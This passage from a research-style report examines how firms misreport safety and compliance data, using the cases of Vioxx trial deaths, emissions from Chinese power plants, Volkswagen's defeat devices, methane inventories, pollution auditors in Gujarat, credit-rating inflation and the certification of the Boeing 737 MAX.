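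Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. It also said that it had told the FDA about them in 2000 and presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, as ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* reported. Fixing a cut-off date in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from ending the count when it suits them. But a memo of 5 July 2000 showed that at least two of the authors knew of the heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first revision of the article, so they could have mentioned them in it. Curfman and colleagues also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

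The article's interpretation probably did more harm than the missing cases. The article attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so its results were consistent with either explanation, including the one that suited Merck.

Merck was already running trials that could help settle the question. They compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether it could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits to compare Merck's internal calculations with what it sent to the FDA.

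| Trial | Deaths in the internal analysis, April 2001 (Vioxx / placebo) | Deaths in the submission to the FDA, July 2001 (Vioxx / placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| 091, patients with Alzheimer's disease | 13 / 3 | 14 / 8 |
| 078, patients with milder memory problems | 21 / 9 | 15 / 9 |
| Both | 34 / 12 | 29 / 17 |

Each group had a little over 1,000 patients. In April, a Merck statistician estimated that Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of death. In its July submission, Merck concluded that the deaths did not point to any specific increase in risk.

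Both columns add up to 46 deaths, but they include different deaths. The internal analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop taking the drug. In trial 078, the submission seems to have counted only deaths during treatment or up to 14 days later. If a patient stopped taking Vioxx because of chest pain and died a month later, that death would not be counted. This change removed six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. In trial 091, the submission counted deaths for longer than the internal analysis did, until three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo.

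Each method is defensible by itself, and counting only deaths during treatment can be more sensitive if a drug does harm only while people are taking it. But Merck's plan for these trials specified intention-to-treat analysis for safety, and the submission counted deaths over a different period for each trial. In both trials, the period used made Vioxx look safer. From outside, this looks like selective choice of method, though it does not show what the people who prepared the submission believed.

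In December 2001, the FDA asked Merck whether the trials' safety board knew of the extra deaths and whether it was ethical to continue trial 078. Merck answered that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. Slides it had circulated the previous month for an internal meeting showed a significantly higher risk of death on Vioxx by either method of counting. Trial 078 had no safety board, and Merck hadn't informed the hospitals' ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety problem. The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died, a difference that by itself could be due to chance.

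By the end of the two trials, 57 patients in the Vioxx group had died, compared with 29 in the placebo group. Heart disease caused 21 of the deaths in the Vioxx group and 6 in the placebo group. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. The journal articles on the trials, published in 2004 and 2005, mentioned deaths but included no statistical test of the difference, and both described Vioxx as well tolerated.

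American Medical News (2008) reported that Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, and that Merck said the charges were "false, misleading" or lacked context. But the paper's main figures come from Merck's own documents.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after the safety board of the APPROVe trial recommended stopping the study (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo in people at risk of bowel polyps, and found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease. More than 80 million people had taken the drug, and *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies the two figures to suggest as many as 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. The true number is probably much lower, because the increase in APPROVe appeared after 18 months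 of treatment and many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks.

The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000, but Vioxx's label did not carry a warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in the journal that published VIGOR, blamed both Merck and the FDA. A regulator with more data than the public can still act slowly. For the Alzheimer's trials, the FDA initially had only the counts that Merck had chosen.

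### Trial registration and mandatory results

The simplest remedy for hidden trials is to make companies announce them before they know the results. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post their results, normally within a year of finishing.

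In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with the FDA's files for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) appeared with their unfavourable result plainly stated, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to almost nothing when they included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no bias for the two newest drugs.

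Their list of the 30 trials also suggests that registration mattered. All 22 trials with a registry number reached a journal in some form, compared with two of the eight without one. However, one article combined two failed registered trials and presented them as a success. The unregistered trials may also have been older, from a time when hiding a failure was more acceptable. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials, but could not separate the effect of registration from that of the wider change in attitudes either.

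Mandatory posting of trial results has made harms easier to see. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the registry entries for 202 trials with the matching journal articles. It found that 99% of the entries gave all serious adverse events for each treatment group, compared with 63% of the articles. There is less evidence on whether the articles have improved, since the 2022 update covered only how well the drugs worked. The registry would not have solved the problem in Study 329, because a company can post a complete table with some events in the wrong category.

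Many companies and universities have also ignored the duty to report. In a 2020 investigation cited by Oostrom, Piller found that compliance was below 50% and that the government had never fined anyone. By the 2022 update, the government could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines, but it had not collected them. Some journals that officially required registration were still publishing unregistered trials.

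## Pollution and emissions that firms measure themselves

Pollution leaves the site, so anyone with a suitable instrument can measure it from a nearby road or from a satellite, whereas a drug trial's raw data stay with the company and the regulator. Researchers can therefore compare firms' reports with independent readings, and they have found large gaps. Some firms falsified their results, while others may have applied an official formula correctly and still underreported their emissions.

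### How firms arrive at a figure

Some factories have a continuous monitor, an instrument in the chimney that records a pollutant's concentration around the clock. The firm has little control over any single reading, but it maintains the instrument. Depending on the rules, it may also choose which chimneys have one and what to report while the instrument is not working.

Other firms rely on periodic tests, in which someone measures emissions for a few hours and regulators treat the result as typical of the rest of the year. The firm can prepare for the test, for example by burning cleaner fuel that day. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, note that occasional readings, often taken by hand, may be particularly easy to manipulate, as the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors found.

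In the cheapest method, the firm counts its equipment or activity and multiplies the count by an emission factor, an average measured elsewhere. If the factor for a valve is 2 kg of methane a year, a site with 300 valves reports 600 kg, whether or not any of them leak. The firm has some discretion over the count, and sometimes over which factor to use.

An emission factor can be too low even if everyone is honest. Suppose 990 of 1,000 gas wells leak 1 kg of methane an hour, and the other ten, which have a stuck valve or an open tank hatch, leak 200 kg. The true average is about 3 kg. A researcher who measures 30 wells at random has about a 74% chance of missing all ten bad ones, and would then set the factor at 1 kg, a third of the true value. A sample that included a bad well would give a factor far too high. These high estimates offset the low ones on average, but most studies of this size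 would underestimate emissions.

### Chinese power plants

In July 2014, China cut the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust. The new limit was 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and populous areas mostly around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Many plants already had to post hourly readings online from continuous monitors.

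Karplus and colleagues compared these readings with measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not influence. A satellite cannot separate one chimney's emissions from those of its neighbours, so they used 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 km. The table converts their logarithmic estimates into percentages.

| | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
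|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | no change |

Even if the plants report accurately, the satellite readings may fall less than the plants' own, because the satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources. Outside the key regions, when the researchers used only the most isolated plants, both sets of readings fell almost equally. The plants there seem to have cut their emissions roughly as much as they reported.

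Plants in the key regions reported the larger cut, but satellite readings there showed no fall. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 190 monthly observations, and the data are consistent with a real fall of up to about 17%. But if the satellite readings had followed the plants' reports as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have fallen by about 28%.

The plants measured their emissions with instruments, so emission factors cannot explain the gap. Higher emissions from other polluters nearby could have offset a real cut, but monitors at other factories showed no significant increase. Those factories also measured their own emissions, but they had less reason to misreport because the new limit did not apply to them. Heating boilers, which run only in winter, did not affect the result.

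One remaining explanation is that plants falsified readings or left out bad ones. When plants in the key regions reported that their pollution controls had broken down, their data went missing for an average of 19 days, and afterwards their readings were within the limit much more often. Plants elsewhere showed little change after such breakdowns. The other explanation is that plants may have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, in which case the readings would be genuine but would understate total emissions.

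Both explanations involve a response to the limit. The regional difference supports this, because bad monitors alone should not have produced a gap mainly where compliance was hardest. China's penalties for falsifying data had also historically been lower than those for breaking the limit, so a plant that could not comply had little to lose by falsifying.

However, misreporting was far from universal. Before the deadline, plants in the key regions met their limit in almost every hour. Afterwards, they reported meeting the new limit only about half the time, and nearly half of them still had not complied by June 2016. Plants that felt free to invent readings would probably not have reported so much noncompliance.

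### Volkswagen

Volkswagen is the clearest example of a firm falsifying a periodic test. American limits on nitrogen oxides from new cars became much stricter in the mid-2000s. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that supervisors in its engine department had realised they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and also sold well, so they had software written to recognise the official test.

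The emissions test was easy for software to recognise. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a published sequence of speeds, so the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car used its full emission controls if these matched the test and weakened them otherwise.

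To find out how clean diesel cars sold in the United States were in ordinary driving, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had researchers at West Virginia University test three of them in 2013. The researchers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them on roads in and beyond California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving alone could not explain Volkswagen's results.

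The road results did not prove intent, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulator retested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the difference. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. The EPA said that about 480,000 cars in the United States with the smaller diesel engine had the software, and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

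The laboratory instruments correctly recorded what came out of the exhaust, and nobody had to falsify a measurement. The EPA audited carmakers' data and retested some vehicles, but this did not help while it used the same procedure. An outside reviewer who repeats a predictable test can confirm the result without learning how the product behaves in use.

A carmaker can get part of the same advantage without detecting the test. If the test covers only mild temperatures and gentle acceleration, engineers can tune the engine to be cleanest in those conditions and accept more pollution in others. They may not think of this as cheating, because their job is to meet the test. A narrow test rewards both this tuning and illegal software like Volkswagen's. After the scandal, the EPA added tests that it did not describe to carmakers in advance, and since 2017 the European Union has required road tests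 with portable analysers for new types of car.

### Toxic releases and air monitors

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish their releases of toxic chemicals in the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, which now covers more than 21,000 sites. Many of the figures are estimates, and firms have a reason to report falling emissions because the main pressure on them is bad publicity.

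*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the emissions plants reported with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large falls in a chemical, the monitors did not always show a similar fall. Plants may have exaggerated their progress, but monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, and a plant can report a fall just by changing how it estimates its releases. The comparison is better evidence that the reported trend was unreliable than that anyone deliberately misreported it.

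Some errors in the inventory make companies look worse than they are. Reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found figures that seemed to show dangerous emissions nobody had acted on, then learned that the figures were wrong. A company trying to protect its reputation would not overstate its emissions on purpose, so carelessness is the likelier cause. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many companies that had not reported at all, but most were small polluters, so their absence had made little difference to the totals.

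The EPA checks the reports by contacting facilities with the largest releases, the highest risk scores or the biggest changes from the year before. This should catch many careless errors. It is less likely to catch steady under-reporting, because a medium-sized plant that reports half its true releases every year shows no sudden change.

### Methane from oil and gas

Oil and gas sites emit methane, a potent greenhouse gas, when equipment leaks or operators vent gas on purpose. The sources are small, scattered and often intermittent, so inventories have relied heavily on emission factors.

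In *Assessment of methane emissions from the US oil and gas supply chain* (2018), Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, give or take 2 million. That is 2.3% of the gas produced, and about 60% more than in the EPA's inventory. They used ground-based measurements at individual facilities, checked the results against aircraft observations in areas that produced about 30% of American gas, and scaled them up to the whole country. They thought the inventory probably missed gas released when equipment was not working normally.

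The EPA compiles that inventory itself, so the 60% does not directly measure how much companies under-reported. In *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production*, Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021) tested whether better emission factors could explain the difference. They collected about 3,700 measurements of individual valves, tanks and other parts, and recalculated emissions from production sites as the EPA does, by multiplying emission factors by equipment counts. To allow for rare, very large leaks, they repeatedly drew random samples from the measurements instead of using a single average.

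They estimated 6.6 million tonnes for 2015, compared with 3.6 million in the EPA's inventory. Their figure was close to that of Alvarez and colleagues for the same sites, although they started from individual parts rather than whole facilities. Storage tanks and equipment leaks accounted for the gap with the EPA. For leaks, their equipment counts were nearly the same as the EPA's, so that part of the difference must have come from the emission factors. Much of the data behind the EPA's factors dated from the 1990s.

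This is good evidence that most of the national gap can arise without any company misreporting. It isn't conclusive about how much each source emits, because some of the new data were limited. All the tank measurements, for example, came from one study around Fort Worth, Texas.

Measurements in the Gulf of Mexico also suggest a problem with methods. *Excess methane emissions from shallow water platforms* reports an aircraft survey in which the official figures for carbon dioxide were generally consistent with the observations, but those for methane were too low. Most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, and those emissions are fairly easy to calculate. If operators had understated whatever made them look bad, the carbon dioxide figures would probably be too low as well.

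A single national factor will also be wrong for many sites. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that organised the field studies behind the 2018 estimate, has since published measurements of American oil and gas emissions that are over four times the EPA's figure. The share of gas lost ranged from less than 1% in some producing areas to nearly 8% in others, so a company in one of the worst areas could apply an average factor correctly and still report only a small fraction of its emissions.

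Evidence from western Canada also suggests that incentives matter. *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities* describes an aerial survey of heavy-oil wells where gas comes up with the oil. Operators significantly under-reported the gas they vented, and the worst emitters were wells of little or no value. About 81% of the methane came from ground-level vents that release this gas, so the operators must have known they were releasing it, even if they didn't know how much. The owner of a nearly worthless well has the least to gain from paying to capture or measure the gas.

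Some of the gap between reported and actual emissions is legal. *Recent Advances Toward Transparent Methane Emissions Monitoring* notes that some heavy-oil sites report zero methane even though they occasionally release measurable amounts, because they have to report only emissions above a threshold. A regulator who adds up such reports will get a total that is too low even if every operator follows the rules.

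### American greenhouse-gas reporting in 2026

Regulators can replace an emission factor that researchers have shown to be too low, and companies' reactions reveal something about their incentives. In 2024 the EPA revised the method that oil and gas companies must use to report methane. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), written for a news site critical of the industry, traces companies' responses using public records and accounts of trade meetings. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, and another expected an increase of about 16%. EQT, a large gas producer, gave the new method as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025.

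According to Santarsiero, many companies publicly asked the EPA to keep its reporting programme while the industry lobbied to weaken the new method. Companies might sincerely believe that the new method exaggerates their emissions. But they have little reason to campaign against an emission factor that understates them, so errors in the industry's favour are likely to last longer than errors against it. Self-serving bias can therefore affect reported emissions through the official method, even if every company applies it honestly.

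In 2022 Congress created a charge on methane from oil and gas facilities with high emissions, which meant that under-reporting would save firms money as well as embarrassment. In July 2025 a new law postponed the charge, which will now apply only to emissions from 2034 onward. The delay weakened the incentive to under-report, but also the case for spending money on accurate measurement.

Some 8,000 sites reported 2.6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases to the wider programme for 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump EPA to Stop Tracking Emissions From Biggest Polluters* (2025), but the programme may end. In September 2025, the EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to free 46 of the 47 source categories from reporting after their 2024 data. It would also suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. The agency treated that sector separately because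 Congress had required it to report, as E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* explains. The EPA (2026) argued in a fact sheet that the programme had no material effect on the agency's core work.

In February 2026 the agency moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October, by which time it expected to have finalized the proposal. Environmental groups challenged the delay in court in April. The proposal was still not final on 13 October, according to *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026).

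Satellites and aircraft can find large leaks without the companies' help. Under another 2024 rule, approved outside groups would send the EPA remote-sensing data on such leaks, but in 2025 the agency delayed this by 18 months. Remote sensing cannot yet replace reports from every site. In the Chinese study, only 16% of the power plants with monitors were isolated enough for the satellite comparison. And to detect under-reporting, researchers still need the owner's report to compare with their measurements.

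## Auditors and rating agencies paid by the firm they assess

A regulator without the staff to check every firm's figures can make each firm hire an outside reviewer, and some AI developers now use one voluntarily. The reviewer has no direct stake in a low risk estimate, but a firm that chooses and pays its reviewer can replace it after an unwelcome finding. Company auditors work on these terms, and they approved most of the weak financial controls that later led to corrected accounts. That doesn't show that the fee was to blame, since weaknesses are hard to find. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence.

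### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required Gujarat's more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their licence every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence for an inaccurate report. Even with these safeguards, each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

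In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, should have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

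- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

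The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at some of these plants too. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The figures for all pollutants are derived from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Plant hires auditor: audit | Plant hires auditor: recheck | Reformed system: audit | Reformed system: recheck |
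|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| All pollutants, just under the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Particles in chimney gas, just under the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The gap was widest for particles. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% met the particle limit, but the rechecks found that only 41% did.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors invented readings, since a made-up pass costs less than a measured one. Some plants may also have run their filters properly only for the audit, because they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the recheck would be. But that can't explain why the rechecks also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean chimney would have no reason to report a figure just under the limit.

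Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four researchers' own research network, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The 0.21 estimate is also partly due to a few extremely high readings at plants outside the reform, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap such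 readings.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when it was more than ten times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

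The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee and the rechecks. Pay for accuracy started a year later, which provides some weaker evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations then, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. But all the auditors in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

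Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. An auditor known to be lenient would still attract more customers without random assignment, even if rechecks occasionally caught a false report.

Gujarat adopted only some of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in January 2015, but by 2019 it had not started the on-site rechecks, and its officials reviewed the audit reports instead. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore not a good forecast for the version Gujarat uses. Even the full package might work less well over a longer period, since the people doing the rechecks could start to collude with the auditors.

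### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down, for how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years between the two changes to test whether the payer affects the rating.

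While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. If the bonds had improved, Moody's ratings would have risen too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. In a 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year.

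The higher ratings may have been more accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) points out that an issuer under contract with an agency may give it private information. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and these agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies. S&P may therefore have been too harsh before 1974, particularly on weaker companies, for which private information could be most useful. Better information and bias towards the customer could also both have raised ratings. The 1974 switch is good evidence that the payer affects the rating, but not that the ratings got worse.

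### Adjustments beyond the model

Ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis are much harder to defend. A CDO pools many debts and sells claims on them in slices. The top slice is paid first, so it is the safest, and a bank assembling a CDO wants as much of it as possible to be rated AAA. Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software and often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. A bank that could not agree with an agency could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

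*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) using data from one of the top rating agencies. The 2009 draft compares the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The agency's adjustments to the model's results raised the AAA share by 12.1 percentage points on average, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. For the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA share under the model, the adjustments raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

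Neither the experience of the CDO's manager nor protections such as insurance, which might have justified departing from the model, explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency also departed from its published standard for defaults. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. Together, the two departures meant that the AAA slices had, on average, only enough protection for a BBB rating.

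The same agency had another team that monitored CDOs after the sale. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs, using monitoring reports from within 180 days of the first rating. Both teams used the same model, but only the rating team dealt with clients. On average, the monitoring team assumed that the correlation between defaults was about 15% higher than the rating team did, and it rated the underlying debts a third of a notch lower (a notch is one step, such as A to A−). The more the monitoring team raised a CDO's correlation, the more severely that CDO tended to be downgraded later.

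Changes in the debts between the two reports do not seem to explain the gap, since the gap also appeared in CDOs whose pools were almost complete at the first rating and in those from before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. Nobody assigned analysts to the teams at random, so the monitoring team may have been better at the job. Griffin and Tang doubt this because the rating team was generally thought to have higher pay and more staff.

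An issuer can also shop around for the highest of several honest ratings, which favours optimistic errors, much like the winner's curse among banks competing for a loan. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tests whether such shopping was the main problem with CDOs. If it was, slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than those rated AAA by only one, but they defaulted more often. The agencies also raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests they were changing their judgments to win business.

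### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

The usual defence of these arrangements is that an assessor with many clients has a reputation to protect. If an agency became known for worthless ratings, investors would stop trusting it and issuers would have no reason to pay it. Losing that future business should cost the agency more than it could gain by pleasing one client.

Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to the idea that reputation can keep auditors honest. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that hired their own auditors. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but the best showed no bias. More accurate auditors seemed to earn higher fees, although the sample was too small to be sure. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties, possibly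 because cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. Dirty plants could still hire lenient auditors, so reputation did not help the regulator much with the plants it most needed to identify.

Rating agencies also have a reputation among the issuers who hire them, which may push them in the opposite direction. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied what S&P did after it lost issuers' business. In July 2011, S&P found an inconsistency in how it rated one type of bond backed by commercial mortgages. It withdrew its preliminary ratings of a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. For more than a year afterward, issuers stopped hiring S&P to rate such bonds.

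Afterwards, S&P eased its standards relative to other agencies and recovered part of its business. In an earlier draft, Baghai and Becker estimate that its ratings rose to between 0.1 and 0.3 notches above those of Moody's and Fitch for the same securities. The difference was larger for large deals and frequent issuers, and did not appear in other types of commercial mortgage bond. So a damaged reputation seems to have made S&P more lenient, at least in this market.

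*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examined company loans whose interest rate rises if a rating agency downgrades the borrower. For example, under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but one from A to A− could have cost about $225,000 a year. An agency concerned only with accuracy would ignore this difference. The paper found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made the downgrade about 26% less likely in any quarter.

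Shopping for a lenient agency cannot easily explain this result, because it also holds when the researchers follow the same loan over time. It persisted even when a crash in commodity prices made some borrowers' troubles obvious, so hidden bad news is not a good explanation either. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the American government over their inflated pre-crisis ratings and renewed their commitment to quality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the effect weakened afterwards.

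Charging investors again might not remove the conflict, because investors may also prefer a particular rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings tended to suit the investor who was their client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. In Gujarat's reformed system, by contrast, the auditor's fee came from a pool, not directly from a client with a stake in the reading.

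## Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX

Gujarat's pollution auditors worked for separate firms, but in American aviation, many of the people who approve a new aircraft's design on the government's behalf are employees of its manufacturer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then obtained internal records of a kind that researchers in other industries rarely see, which make it possible to follow Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft decision by decision.

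### Delegation and hazard classes

Before airlines can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that its design meets the safety rules. The agency has few engineers, so it lets large manufacturers appoint some of their own employees as authorised representatives, who approve tests and analyses on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its judgments are severe, but it relies largely on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

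Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how many gave in to the pressure.

To assess a design, a manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and classifies each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. FAA guidance defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. More severe failures must be rarer and need more analysis. The failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophic failure.

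Suppose a sensor gives a false reading on 1 flight in 100,000. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would have about seven false readings a year. If the software acts only when two independent sensors agree, both would have to fail on the same flight, which would happen about once in 10 billion flights. The class therefore works as a threshold. For a failure below it, the manufacturer may be able to use one sensor and rely on the pilots, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the failure is below the threshold.

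### The promise of no simulator training

The MAX updated the existing 737 with larger engines to compete with a new Airbus model. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines time and money. In a 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

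The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When a sensor showed that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

In May 2013, the MAX's chief project engineer listed a change connected with the MCAS software among the risks to the training goal. Weeks later, other employees discussed how to describe MCAS and noted in their minutes that emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system called speed trim, and an authorised representative agreed. This is the most direct evidence that the training goal influenced what Boeing told the regulator.

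Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence from regulators, so the dispute is about emphasis, which can determine how closely a regulator looks. An international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups within the FAA had received details of MCAS in fragments. The panel believed the FAA would probably have required a special paper on MCAS if its staff had fully understood the software. None of the 88 such papers produced during the MAX's certification was specifically about MCAS.

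### More authority, but no new assessment

MCAS was originally meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a version that could work at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

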